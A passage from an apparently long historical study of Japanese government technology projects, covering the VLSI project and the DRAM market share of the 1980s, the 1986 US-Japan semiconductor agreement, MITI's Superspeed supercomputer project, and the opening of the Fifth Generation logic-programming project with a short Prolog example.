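| 256K | 1983, Fujitsu | About 90 percent of the world market at the peak |
| 1M | 1986, Toshiba | Over 70 percent of the market for DRAMs of all sizes until about 1990 |

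The 90 percent figure comes from Sigurdson's *VLSI Revisited* (2004), where it refers to 256K chips. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances* applies the same figure to all DRAMs. That is probably too high, because the museum elsewhere puts the overall share at 80 percent in 1987.

American companies could still make advanced memory. IBM built megabit chips for its own 3090 mainframes, and Tom's Hardware's *40 years ago we entered the megabit memory era* credits IBM rather than Toshiba with opening that era. *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), a study for the US Congress, notes that IBM and AT&T still made 256K and megabit DRAMs for their own use. But American companies had lost the open market, where most computer makers bought their memory.

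Japan's share of all semiconductors rose later and less steeply. In 2018 METI, MITI's successor, wrote that the VLSI project had raised it from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. But the museum puts the share at only about 25 percent in 1980, the year the project ended, so practically all the rise came afterwards. Such a delay is normal for research, but it also fits any other cause that took effect around 1980.

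Sources disagree about who was ahead in 1986. According to the museum, Japan passed the United States that year, with NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi as the three largest suppliers. Webre puts the American share of integrated circuits that year at 55 percent and the Japanese share at 40 percent. His figures include the chips that companies such as IBM made for themselves, and the museum's probably do not. By 1989 Japan was well ahead, with 53 percent of the world market against 37 percent for the United States, according to Sigurdson.

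### The American exits and the 1986 agreement

American companies had more than three-quarters of the open market for DRAMs in the mid-1970s and less than a quarter by the mid-1980s. Their output still grew over the decade because the market grew so much, but several stopped making DRAMs, including Intel in 1985. Intel had done more than almost any other company to create the DRAM market, but its share had fallen to 4 or 5 percent by 1984. Cadence, a supplier of chip-design software, describes Intel as strong on technology and weak at manufacturing at low cost. Sigurdson writes that Texas Instruments also stopped making DRAMs, but Webre, writing at the time, found it still selling them in 1987.

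The worst losses came during a worldwide slump, which made the Japanese advance look larger than it was. World semiconductor production fell by 13.2 percent between 1984 and 1985, and American production fell by 19.4 percent. Webre points out that American production would have fallen as much as world production even if every producer had kept its market share. Lost market share therefore explains about a third of the American decline, and weak demand explains the rest.

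In June 1985 the American chip makers' trade association filed a complaint against Japan with the US Trade Representative. Micron, an American memory maker, and Intel then filed complaints of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the home price. In 1986 the US International Trade Commission ruled that Japanese 64K DRAMs had damaged the American industry. The two governments reached an agreement that summer and signed it in September.

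The Japanese and US governments did not publish the full terms of their chip agreement. The published terms required Japanese producers to sell memory chips at or above their average cost of production, which the US Department of Commerce calculated from the firms' own data. Japanese users were to buy more American chips, and the United States suspended its dumping investigations.

The agreement worked badly at first. The first price floors quadrupled DRAM prices in the United States overnight. Japanese producers did not cut their output, so a glut built up in Japan. Some of the surplus went to electronics makers in other countries, who could then undercut American makers paying the higher price. MITI said it could not make the producers restrain their output, and persuaded them to do so only after Washington threatened trade restrictions. Washington nevertheless imposed tariffs on $300 million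 worth of Japanese goods in 1987. By that September DRAMs were scarce, and the American chip makers who had lobbied for the agreement for two years wanted looser enforcement.

MITI had an obvious reason to claim weakness while it was bargaining. But it had needed months to persuade five firms to accept a single laboratory, and they agreed in order to get a subsidy. The difficulty over output in 1986 is more evidence that the ministry could not simply direct the industry, though many Americans assumed it did.

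### What the project could have contributed

Sigurdson reports a consensus that the VLSI project was exceptionally successful at promoting technology. In his view, it raised the manufacturing standard of all five members and so contributed to their gains in memory chips. Ham, Linden and Appleyard write in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (1998) that the project and the parallel projects at NTT later received credit for Japan's catching up. According to METI, products using the project's results had sales of more than 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983.

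That is about thirty times what the project cost. The figure shows that the firms used the results widely, but not how much they would have sold without them. A company that used the project's improved etching process would presumably have sold chips anyway, perhaps somewhat later or with more defects.

Sigurdson estimates that the project increased VLSI research funds by about 20 billion yen in 1976 and 1977, and that it was worth 3 to 4 percent of Japanese firms' semiconductor sales in its early years. METI puts government subsidies to the five firms and the association at 0.3 to 0.5 percent of sales at most between 1973 and 1984. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because METI counts only state money and divides it by the companies' entire sales, which included much besides chips, while Sigurdson includes what the firms paid themselves and divides by chip sales alone. If the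 state paid 43 percent of the project, its part of Sigurdson's figure was roughly 1.5 percent of chip sales, which helped the firms but was not enough to sustain the industry.

The evidence that the project helped is stronger for chip-making equipment. Until the early 1980s an American company, GCA, had about 90 percent of the world market for steppers. Nikon introduced its stepper in 1980 and Canon followed in 1983, and together they came close to dominating the market. By 1986, according to Webre, Japanese suppliers made 60 percent of the chip-making equipment bought in Japan, but only 11 percent of that bought in the United States. Anyone could buy the Japanese machines, but American chip makers bought few, so most of the benefit went to Japanese chip makers.

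Nikon and Canon were suppliers to the project rather than members. Sigurdson writes that the association paid them for equipment and services but did not share its research results with them or admit them to its discussions, so that outsiders would not make unjustified gains. The two companies therefore learned less from the project's research than people often suppose. They may still have gained a great deal from the orders and from having five demanding customers who wanted the same thing.

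The project's main technical forecast was also wrong. Its planners expected that chip makers would need electron beams in the 1980s to print ever finer circuits. Optical steppers improved faster than the planners had expected, and manufacturers continued to print wafers with light. According to Sigurdson, the project had no second stage for this reason and because Americans criticized the subsidies. Some of the work on electron beams was still useful, because chip makers needed them to make masks. But the firms won the market of the 1980s with optical printing, which had not been the main focus of their joint laboratory.

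### Where the memory chips came from

The lead in 64K chips came too soon for the joint laboratory to have been its main cause. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2012), the five firms had started developing DRAMs in 1972 and had finished research and development on a 16K chip by 1976, the year the project began. The museum cites both this existing skill and the consortium's help as reasons for the growth in sales around 1980. NEC presented a 64K chip to other engineers in 1978, at about the time the laboratory finished its first electron-beam machines.

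Even the 256K chips of 1983, on which Japan's share was highest, used lines about two micrometres wide, while the laboratory had designed its electron-beam machines for lines of one micrometre or less. The laboratory's research on silicon could have helped earlier, since warped wafers and crystal defects spoil chips of any size. The two group laboratories' applied work may also have helped, but little of it was really joint. If that work sped up the 64K chip, it did so because public money supported company research, not because of the pooling that had impressed foreigners.

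NTT deserves more credit for the early memory chips than most foreign accounts gave it. Chuma and Hashimoto list the organisations that first presented each generation of chip at the main technical conferences or in the leading journal. Their list includes both NTT and NEC, one of its chief suppliers, for the 64K chip in 1978, the 256K chip in 1980 and the megabit chip in 1984. NTT's own VLSI projects had aimed at the 64K and 256K memories, and its suppliers turned the research into products.

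Japanese press reports of the time said MITI's project was more concerned with logic chips and NTT's with memory. The critics Sigurdson quotes complain that MITI's project focused almost entirely on DRAM manufacturing. Both accounts can be right, because MITI wanted better computers, which need logic chips, but DRAMs are convenient for developing a manufacturing process. As Webre explains, a DRAM's identical cells work like a test pattern, so engineers can see at once where a process fails. Companies also make DRAMs by the million, which gives them many chances to learn from mistakes.

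These critics are company insiders, and Sigurdson reports their opinions as "a contrarian view" of the project. Some argue strongly that it helped only the equipment makers. They say that the laboratory's researchers had little support from their own companies' business departments, and that the firms took part because nobody refuses money. Sigurdson does not name them, so it is hard to judge how typical they are. The Mitsubishi Electric people whom 谷 questioned were more favourable, perhaps because a weaker firm had more to gain. The insiders also concede a good deal by saying that the equipment makers benefited, because chip makers with better machines make better chips.

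### Yields, investment and customers

Much of the competition in DRAMs was over yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work. It costs about as much to process a wafer with many faulty chips as one with few, so the cost of each working chip is

cost per working chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips on the wafer × yield).

If a company raises its yield from 40 to 60 percent, for example, its cost per working chip falls by a third. It can then undercut a rival that has the same design and machines.

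Sigurdson names quality control, and the high yields it produced, as an important reason for Japan's success. The museum also credits quality, along with reliable supply and low prices made possible by heavy investment. Some of the high yields came from design, because manufacturers built spare cells into the larger 256K chips to replace defective ones. Much came from the daily running of factories. A joint laboratory could help by explaining why wafers warp, but it could not run a production line. Chuma and Hashimoto cite a survey by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which Japanese factories still had better yields than American ones in the early 1990s.

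Japanese firms also increased their investment faster. According to Webre, their capital spending on semiconductors was about a third of the American level in 1979, and by the mid-1980s they were spending more than the Americans. About a dozen large electronics companies dominated the Japanese industry, and chips were a small part of their sales. They could pay for new factories with profits from other products and keep building during a slump. Americans called this cross-subsidy. Most American companies that sold chips on the open market made little else, so a slump directly reduced their investment. The Japanese advantage came from the structure of the companies, which was much older than the VLSI project.

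Demand also helped the Japanese chip makers. Their exports to the United States rose sharply in the late 1970s because American producers could not meet their own customers' orders, and computer makers that tried Japanese memory found it good. At home, Japanese makers of video recorders and game machines bought large numbers of chips, and in 1984 demand for semiconductors in Japan was 50 percent higher than the year before.

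These facts suggest that the five firms would probably have led in 64K DRAMs without a joint laboratory, since they already had the skill, the capital and an opening in the American market. The project more plausibly contributed to the lead in the 256K and megabit generations, when Japanese steppers were in use and the work on masks and silicon had had time to reach the factories. It probably widened the lead and brought the weaker members closer to the stronger ones.

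Comparing members with outsiders does not show how much the consortium contributed to Japan's lead. According to Ham and colleagues, the five members sold $36.6 billion worth of integrated circuits in 1995, and five other large Japanese makers sold $10.8 billion. But the members included Japan's leading computer makers, which is why MITI chose them, so they would probably have been ahead without the consortium. An outsider could evidently keep up with the technology, since Matsushita, which was not a member, was among the first to present a 16M DRAM in 1988.

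### What the statistical studies found

Researchers cannot tell from one project what would have happened without it, but they can study many projects to see whether firms in consortia generally did better than similar firms outside. Branstetter and Sakakibara found in *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998) that firms that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more from it. They allowed for the possibility that productive firms join more consortia. Part of the gain came from knowledge passing between members.

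Branstetter and Sakakibara's later article, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, estimates the size of the effect. They collected data on nearly all the joint company projects involving the Japanese government between 1980 and 1992, of which about 145 were usable. The Japanese Patent Office helped them match each project's goals to patent classes. They counted every member's patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar firms that had not joined.

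In a first estimate, which took account of research spending and earlier patents, members applied for about 60 percent more patents in their consortium's field than the comparison firms in the year the consortium started. The gap narrowed to about 14 percent by the eighth year, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and then widened again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that members held back promising ideas while the project was running, because until 1990 patents that came directly from joint research often belonged to the consortium.

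The estimate of 60 percent is probably much too high, because the firms that join a project may already have the best prospects in its field. Branstetter and Sakakibara therefore ran a stricter test that controlled for lasting differences between firms' patenting in each field. The advantage of membership was still statistically significant, but it shrank to about 5 percent, measured in US patents.

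They also asked which kinds of consortium did best.

- **Similar technology.** They compared the members' patent portfolios on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical fields). In the strictest test, an increase of 0.2 on this scale went with about a quarter more US patents.
- **Competition between members.** Consortia of firms that sold the same products tended to do worse, but the effect was not reliable.
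- **Basic research.** Consortia that research managers rated as more basic did clearly better. Half a point on a scale of about five went with roughly a third more growth in patenting.
- **Central organisation.** The managers were also asked whether the project had a central laboratory and how tightly its administrators controlled it. More centralised consortia did no better, as far as the data could show.

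The size of a consortium's budget also made little difference, though the authors admit that they could not measure spending well.

The VLSI project ended before the period the study covers, so the study's results apply to it only by analogy. The project's members had similar technology, and Tarui had restricted the joint laboratory to "basic and common" work, which are both good signs, though the members' direct competition with each other may have been a bad one. The finding on central organisation is the hardest to reconcile with the views of the project's admirers, who usually attribute its success to the joint laboratory. But that finding rests on only 53 consortia, and its margin of error is wide enough to include a gain of about a fifth for each point of centralisation.

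A 5 percent increase in patents from consortium membership is modest. Even if the VLSI project had several times the effect of the average consortium, membership alone probably could not have taken Japanese firms from far behind in DRAMs to 80 percent of the market.

Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, examined the broader belief that the Japanese government was good at picking winning industries. They compared how much help industries received through cheap loans from the state development bank, tax relief, subsidies and protection from imports. They focused on whether an industry got more help than the average, because that is what draws capital and workers into it. They found that a disproportionate amount of the help went to industries with low growth, and they found no evidence that it raised productivity. Pinkovskiy (2008),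 in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, repeated the exercise for the 1990s, leaving out import protection. He also found no reliable link between government help and productivity growth, and his measures of policy explained almost none of the difference in that growth between industries.

These results do not show that support for chips failed. Beason and Weinstein studied 13 broad manufacturing industries and counted semiconductors as part of electrical machinery. Governments also help some industries because they are declining, so slow growth can be the cause of support rather than its result. But the studies are evidence against the common inference in the 1980s that an industry favoured by the Japanese state would grow quickly. Official support alone was not a good reason to expect fast growth, since mining and textiles received it too.

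### How the lead ended

Japanese firms kept more than 70 percent of the DRAM market until about 1990, but by 2008 they had about 10 percent. Fujitsu left the business in 1998, Toshiba in 2001 and Mitsubishi Electric in 2002. NEC and Hitachi moved their DRAM operations into a joint company, Elpida, in 1999. Elpida entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2012, and was then acquired by Micron, whose complaint about 64K chips had helped bring about the 1986 agreement.

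The Japanese firms lost their lead even though their research had not fallen behind. Japanese engineers dominated the technical presentations on DRAMs from the 256K chip to the 1G chip, which stores over four thousand times as much. Samsung of South Korea presented little until the mid-1990s, and Micron hardly anything. But Samsung and NEC were the first to produce 64M chips commercially, in 1994, and Samsung alone was first with 128M and 256M chips. Micron became very good at shrinking existing designs, which puts more chips on each wafer. By 1997 its 16M chip took up a fifth of the area of NEC's 1991 original, while NEC had shrunk its own only to about 71 percent of that area. People in the Japanese industry spoke of the "Micron shock".

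Korean producers had set out to take Japan's share of the market, and Webre thought newly industrialising countries would accept initial losses to enter it. Japanese firms had used similar advantages against the Americans ten years earlier, when they invested through slumps and manufactured cheaply. In the early 1990s a recession at home left the Japanese firms short of money for new factories, and in 1996 DRAM prices collapsed. American trade policy may also have helped the Koreans. The 1986 agreement set a minimum price for Japanese chips, which would have made it easier for newcomers to undercut them, and Sigurdson writes that large buyers turned to Korean and Taiwanese suppliers almost as if to punish Japan.

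A lead in DRAMs was hard to keep because the chips were standardized, so a computer maker could replace one company's with another's. A new generation also arrived about every three years, and each time a rival with enough capital had another chance to get in first. Japanese firms overtook American ones at the 64K generation and were overtaken by Samsung after the 64M generation, both times in this way. The Japanese lead lasted about ten to fifteen years, depending on whether one counts to the first large losses of market share or to Samsung's clear lead in new products.

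Intel and other American firms recovered by turning from memory to logic chips just as demand for personal computers was growing fast. Webre noted in 1987 that American firms' position in microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, was much safer than their position in memory had been. Tens of millions of machines already ran software written for American processors. A Japanese company could make a faster or cheaper processor and still find few buyers if the processor could not run that software.

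Most people were slow to see the American recovery coming. American firms gained world market share in 1990 for the first time since 1979, largely because of Intel and Motorola, but analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Gains Ground in World Chip Market* (1991) doubted that this reversed the decline. The United States passed Japan again in 1993, seven years after losing first place, and by 1995 Intel sold more integrated circuits than any other company. Some of Sigurdson's critics blame the VLSI project for part of Japan's loss of the lead. The project had concentrated on manufacturing and left out consumer-electronics firms such as Sharp and Matsushita, which might have pressed for work on processors. These critics probably expect too much of a four-year project, and the software written for American processors would have been an obstacle anyway.

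Japanese companies stayed strong for longer in some of the fields the joint laboratory had actually worked on. Nikon and Canon began to lose the stepper market to the Dutch company ASML in the 1990s, but Japanese companies were still very strong in silicon wafers in 2004, after they had lost most of the memory market.

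## The Superspeed computer project and Japanese supercomputers

In 1981 MITI began the Superspeed project to build a very fast scientific computer with six electronics companies and its own laboratory, ETL. Three of the companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, were already developing their own commercial supercomputers. The project is therefore a useful comparison with the VLSI project, because the companies were working on the same kind of machine both jointly and separately in the same years. The Superspeed project reached its speed target but led to no product. The companies' own machines took most of the Japanese market and seem to have benefited little from the project.

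### How engineers counted speed

Supercomputers are machines for very large scientific calculations. Governments first used them to break codes and simulate nuclear explosions. By the late 1980s engineers also used them to design cars and meteorologists used them to forecast the weather, according to *'Gigaflops battle' resumes*, an Economist article of May 1989 on Papers Past. A machine then cost $5 million to $20 million.

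Scientific programs mostly use floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent so it can represent both very large and very small quantities. Engineers therefore measure a supercomputer's speed in floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second, or flops. A megaflops is a million operations per second and a gigaflops is a billion. The Cray-1, which the American company Cray Research delivered to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1976, had a top speed of 160 megaflops. Cray's X-MP reached 630 megaflops in 1982, according to *Supercomputing in Japan* (Oyanagi, 2006), a survey by a Japanese computer scientist.

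These machines got their speed from vector processing, in which one instruction applies to a whole column of numbers. Calculations that do not fit this pattern have to run one number at a time, on a much slower "scalar" unit. If a share *f* of the operations runs at vector speed *V* and the rest at scalar speed *S*, the average speed is

average speed = 1 ÷ (*f*/*V* + (1 − *f*)/*S*).

*Japanese computing report from S. Jarp CERN* (Kahaner and Jarp, 1991), a study of Japanese machines for the European physics laboratory CERN, put the scalar speed of NEC's 1990 SX-3 at about a hundredth of its peak vector speed. At that ratio, a program with 90 percent of its operations in vector form would have averaged only about 9 percent of the peak speed that makers advertised, and one with 99 percent would have averaged about half. The Economist article points out that the old Cray-1 could finish some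 problems before rivals rated at over 400 megaflops because it had a better compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions.

### The plan

The project's official name was the High-Speed Computing System for Scientific and Technological Uses. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, it began in 1981 and ran for nine years. The companies were Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi Electric, Toshiba and Oki, which was included again after MITI had left it out of the VLSI project.

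The project aimed for 10 gigaflops, about twenty times the speed of existing supercomputers, according to *Japanese project aims at supercomputer that executes 10 gflops*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design. Three parallel research programmes covered fast chips, the design of the whole machine and its software.

Los Alamos charts attached to a US intelligence memorandum, CIA's *Supercomputers* (1983), put the Superspeed project's budget at $200 million for 1982 to 1989. That is $25 million per year, about a third of what the VLSI project had spent per year. This is an early foreign estimate of planned spending, and it is unclear whether it includes the companies' own money.

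In *The High-Speed Computing System for Scientific and Technological Uses Project*, Fransman (2009) gives two main reasons for the project. One was IBM, which had also motivated MITI's earlier computer projects. The other was that established computer technology seemed to be approaching its limits. Conventional computers carried out instructions one after another, and the planners wanted to find out how to make many processors work in parallel. They also wanted chips faster than silicon ones. Companies were reluctant to pay for such research because the results were uncertain, which is a reasonable argument for public funding.

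The project worked on three alternatives to ordinary silicon chips:

- **Gallium arsenide.** Electrons move faster through this material than through silicon, so its transistors can switch faster, but it is harder to work with.
- **High-electron-mobility transistors (HEMTs).** Fujitsu developed this variant of gallium arsenide technology, which switches faster still and gives off less heat.
- **Josephson junctions.** These switches use superconductors, materials that lose their electrical resistance when they are very cold. They are extremely fast, but the computer has to run at very low temperatures.

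IBM had led the work on Josephson computers but gave it up in 1983, partly because the devices were losing their advantage over other technologies. The Japanese project kept working on them.

### What the project delivered

The main machine was PHI, which stands for "parallel, hierarchical and intelligent". It linked four processors, each a fast vector supercomputer, to a shared store of 4 gigabytes. Tests confirmed a top speed of more than 10 gigaflops, which met the project's target. Oyanagi dates the end of the project to 1990.

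ETL built SIGMA-1, an experimental computer with 128 processors, in 1987, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Other Computers*. It was a data-flow machine, which starts each operation as soon as its inputs are available instead of following a fixed order. The project also produced a system for processing satellite images. One part of the system used 4,096 small processors, and two other parts used some gallium arsenide or HEMT chips.

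The new chips worked, but mostly on a small scale. The researchers made a four-bit computer from two Josephson chips that ran at at least a billion cycles a second. A four-bit computer handles numbers only up to 15 in one step, so the machine demonstrated the technology but was far from a supercomputer. They also made gallium arsenide memory chips that held 4 kilobits and delivered data in 1.5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

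Silicon had improved a great deal in the meantime. Fujitsu's commercial VP-2000 supercomputers, which it began shipping in 1990, used 64-kilobit memory chips with an access time of 1.6 nanoseconds. These chips were practically as fast as the project's 4-kilobit chips and held sixteen times as much. The comparison is a little unfair if the researchers made their chips several years earlier, but it shows why a computer maker would have been in no hurry to change materials. The planners of the VLSI project had made a similar mistake when they expected electron beams to replace printing with light.

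The speed target also lost much of its significance before the project ended. The American company ETA Systems had a machine with a claimed top speed of 10 gigaflops by 1987, and in April 1989 NEC announced the SX-3, with four processors and a peak of 22 gigaflops. The Economist article concluded that a Japanese company had "pipped" the ministry's flagship with its own approach to parallel processing, but NEC had only announced its machine. Customers could not test it until August 1990, and Jarp did not expect the four-processor version before 1992. PHI, MITI's prototype, may well have run at 10 gigaflops before any NEC machine did, although NEC was preparing a commercial product.

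### The companies' own supercomputers

Fujitsu built a vector computer, the 230-75 APU, with Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory in 1977. It reached 22 megaflops, and Fujitsu made only two. Hitachi added vector hardware to one of its mainframes the next year. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest computers, says in *Japanese Supercomputer Evolution* (1995) that the success of American machines led the companies to decide in the late 1970s to build vector supercomputers. Their first commercial models came out in 1983.

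The table below compares them with the main American machines and with PHI. Most of the dates and speeds are Oyanagi's.

| Year | Machine | Maker | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | X-MP | Cray | 630 megaflops |
| 1983 | S-810/20 | Hitachi | 630 megaflops |
| 1983 | VP-200 | Fujitsu | 570 megaflops |
| 1985 | SX-2 | NEC | 1.3 gigaflops |
| 1985 | Cray-2 | Cray | 1.95 gigaflops |
| 1987 | S-820 | Hitachi | 3 gigaflops |
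| 1987 | ETA-10 | ETA Systems | 10 gigaflops |
| 1988 | Y-MP | Cray | 4 gigaflops |
| 1990 | VP-2600 | Fujitsu | 5 gigaflops |
| 1990 | PHI | MITI's project | over 10 gigaflops |
| 1990 | SX-3 | NEC | 22 gigaflops |

Japanese makers built their supercomputers by attaching a vector unit to a mainframe they already sold, which kept development costs down and let customers run their existing software. By 1990 they were also basing new mainframes on the scalar processors of their supercomputers. Jarp thought this gave them a strong advantage over Cray, because they could spread development costs over several hundred machines instead of a few dozen.

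The Japanese makers were also strong in chips. The logic chips in the SX-3 had 20,000 gates (the basic switching circuits), compared with 1,000 in the SX-2, and each gate switched more than three times as fast. American supercomputer makers depended on their Japanese rivals for components. FCCSET, a US government committee, reported that Cray bought chips from Fujitsu and ETA bought them from Hitachi, and that both had to pay much more after the 1986 semiconductor agreement, which was meant to protect American chip makers.

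The Japanese companies were weaker in parallel processing and software. All their supercomputers before the SX-3 had a single main processor, while the Y-MP and the ETA-10 had eight. Cray's customers could choose from more than 600 application programs. The Japanese machines ran operating systems derived from the makers' mainframes. European and American buyers did not want these systems. They preferred Unix, and Fujitsu and NEC were only beginning to supply versions of it around 1990.

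### Sales at home and abroad

Jarp counted 127 supercomputers in Japan in 1990, excluding IBM mainframes with vector units and machines that the makers had installed for themselves. Fujitsu had supplied 63, Hitachi 18 and NEC 18, which together accounted for 78 percent of the total, and Cray had supplied 26.

This lead at home is weak evidence that their machines were better. *Supercomputer makers of Tokyo*, an article in Aerospace America, reports that several national universities were buying from Japanese makers at cut-rate prices because the makers wanted to recruit engineering students. Domestic suppliers usually leased their machines, while Cray sold its own with little or no discount. Most of Cray's Japanese customers were businesses, including car manufacturers that needed a crash-simulation program available on Cray machines.

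Jarp counted 71 Cray machines and 19 Japanese ones in Europe. Fujitsu had made 17 of the Japanese machines, which were sold through Siemens or Amdahl. Hitachi did not export its supercomputers. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that Cray had about 75 percent of the world market, and one said the new NEC machine would not change this soon because it had no software.

Politics also held down Japanese exports. In the mid-1990s TOP500 described the US market as virtually closed to Japanese supercomputers. Only three were in use there, two of them by Japanese makers who were adapting programs. TOP500 concluded that Japanese machines had low visibility abroad for political and commercial reasons more than technical ones. That is probably right for the United States, but it does not explain why Cray outsold the Japanese makers almost four to one in Europe, where they could compete more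 freely. Cray's software and its earlier start must have mattered there.

Japanese machines therefore equalled or passed American ones in peak speed by about 1990 but did not displace them in the world market. The Numerical Wind Tunnel, which Fujitsu built with the National Aerospace Laboratory, topped the official rankings of the world's fastest computers for most of the period from 1993 to 1995.

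### Whether the project helped the companies

The Superspeed project cannot have contributed much to the first Fujitsu and Hitachi supercomputers. The companies had decided in the late 1970s to build them, had already built vector hardware, and had products on the market two years after the project began. NEC's SX-2 followed in 1985. The project could have made a real difference only to later generations.

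MITI had trouble making the companies work together. Callon (1995), in *Divided Sun*, a study based on about a hundred interviews, argues that MITI's high-technology consortia were neither cooperative nor successful. MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997) retells his account of NEC and Hitachi engineers working at a Fujitsu site. They were not allowed to take the bus from the railway station, in case they overheard Fujitsu's secrets, and they had to stay in their own rooms unless they needed the toilet. The work required Fujitsu to give the other two companies detailed information about an existing product, which it ultimately refused to do.

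Tarui had avoided this problem in the VLSI project by restricting the joint laboratory to "basic and common" research. A complete supercomputer was too close to what the companies sold. Callon adds that in the 1970s the companies had been short of money and afraid of IBM, whereas by the 1980s their main competitors were one another. The story also suggests that the project was supposed to draw on knowledge from Fujitsu's products, the reverse of what people usually expect from a research consortium.

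TOP500's *'Japan Inc.' and Supercomputers* (1995) offers some evidence on the other side. It says that joint projects partly explain why the three makers' supercomputers had so many design features in common. Jarp's 1991 report had suggested much the same, but the two sources are hardly independent, because the TOP500 pages repeat whole passages of his report. A simpler explanation for the similarity is that all three companies added vector units to mainframes and were competing with Cray. Their machines were already alike in 1983.

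Six companies took part in the project, but only Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC went on to sell supercomputers. If the project had been the main source of the technology, Mitsubishi Electric, Toshiba or Oki might have used it too. These three may have had other reasons to stay out of a small market, but their absence suggests that a company's existing computer business mattered more than its membership in the project.

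The strongest evidence that the project contributed to Japanese supercomputers is in gallium arsenide. Fujitsu's *VPP500 (1992)* describes a commercial supercomputer that used gallium arsenide chips and the same technology as the Numerical Wind Tunnel. Fujitsu had worked on both gallium arsenide and parallel vector processors for MITI, so it probably learned something useful, although the company does not credit the project. Fujitsu might have used gallium arsenide anyway. It developed HEMTs itself, and in the United States the designers of the Cray-3 also chose gallium arsenide without help from MITI.

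Oyanagi lists the Superspeed project among the government projects that produced no commercial product. He was criticising a plan for a new national supercomputer that combined the technologies of the same three makers, so he was not neutral about pooling. His list does not rule out less direct benefits, such as trained engineers, but it agrees with the other evidence. It is fairly certain that the Japanese supercomputers of the 1980s came from the companies' own development, and less certain that the project contributed nothing to the machines of the 1990s. The VLSI project may have done more for Japanese supercomputers, since it helped improve the silicon chips they depended on.

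The state also contributed to Japanese supercomputers through machines built for public laboratories and universities. Oyanagi traces Fujitsu's VPP series to the Numerical Wind Tunnel, Hitachi's SR2201 to a machine for physicists at the University of Tsukuba, and NEC's SX-6 to the Earth Simulator, a computer for climate research. Each machine was built to run particular calculations, and one company could then turn it into a product without giving its designs to a competitor.

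## The Fifth Generation project: plan, machines and results

In 1982 MITI began a project to build computers that would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, with about a thousand processors working at once. Unlike most of MITI's earlier computer projects, the Fifth Generation project was not trying to match an IBM machine. It ran for eleven years and cost about 54 billion yen. Its researchers built parallel machines that reached the lower end of their speed target, but no company turned the machines into a product, and the most ambitious applications in the plan never appeared.

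The name "Fifth Generation" comes from classifying computers by their components. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second transistors, the third integrated circuits and the fourth VLSI chips. MITI's planners wanted the fifth generation to differ in how it worked rather than in what it was made of.

### Facts, rules and inferences

In most programming languages, the programmer writes a sequence of instructions. In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer derives answers from them. The best-known logic language is Prolog, whose first version dates from 1972. A Prolog program can be as short as this:

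```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts: Hana is Ken's parent, and Ken is Yui's parent. The third line is a rule. It says that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and that same Y is a parent of Z. Capital letters stand for unknowns. A user can then type a query:

```
?- grandparent(hana, W).
```

This query looks for someone whose grandparent is Hana. Prolog matches it with the left side of the rule, then has to find Hana's child and that person's child. The first fact gives Ken as Hana's child and the second gives Yui as Ken's child, so W is Yui. Prolog can also use the same three lines to find Yui's grandparent.

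Prolog also searches for answers. Suppose Hana had another child, Mika, listed before Ken in the program. Prolog would try Mika first, find that she has no children, go back to its last choice and try Ken. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) treats this automatic search as part of what makes a language Prolog.

Each successful match between a question and a rule or fact counts as one logical inference, so the first query above takes three. Engineers measured the speed of the new machines in logical inferences per second (LIPS), much as they measured the speed of supercomputers in flops. LIPS is a rough measure because matching two long expressions takes more work than matching two names.

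The planners thought that logic would also solve the problem of parallel computing. An ordinary program fixes the order of its instructions, while a logic program leaves much of the order open. If five rules might answer a question, five processors can try one each, and if a rule has several conditions, different processors can work on them. At the project's outset, Kazuhiro Fuchi, its research director, stressed logic as the key to parallel architecture in *The direction the FGCS Project will take* (1983). Chips were becoming cheap enough to put many processors in one machine. If computers were going to work more with knowledge and do less arithmetic, parallel inference machines could replace ordinary computers.

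The grandparent rule also shows why dividing work among processors was difficult. Its two conditions share the unknown Y. If the second processor waits until the first has found Hana's child, they save no time. If it starts at once, it has to look up everybody's children and discard most of the answers. Much of the project's research concerned which pieces of work to run at the same time and how the processors should pass partial results to each other.

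### The plan of 1981

MITI had the Japan Information Processing Development Center study the idea from 1979. A committee and its subcommittees, with well over a hundred members, held more than a hundred meetings in about three years. They also discussed workstations, distributed computing and scientific supercomputers, and MITI put the supercomputer work into the separate Superspeed project. The committee presented its plan to Japanese and foreign specialists at a conference in October 1981.

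The plan called for a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). The project's first machine reached 35,000 LIPS in 1983, so even the lower target required a machine nearly three thousand times as fast. The planners also set long-term targets for applications. A machine translation system was to have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and translate with 90 percent accuracy, leaving people to correct the rest. Consultation systems, which answer questions as a human expert would, were to work with 10,000 rules.

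The ten-year plan had three stages: three years for basic technology, four for small and medium subsystems, and three for the complete prototype. MITI later added a fourth year to the last stage. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the planners left the details of each stage until the end of the previous one. MITI also had to negotiate the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year. Any foreign reader who took the 1981 plan as a ten-year commitment therefore overestimated how firm it was.

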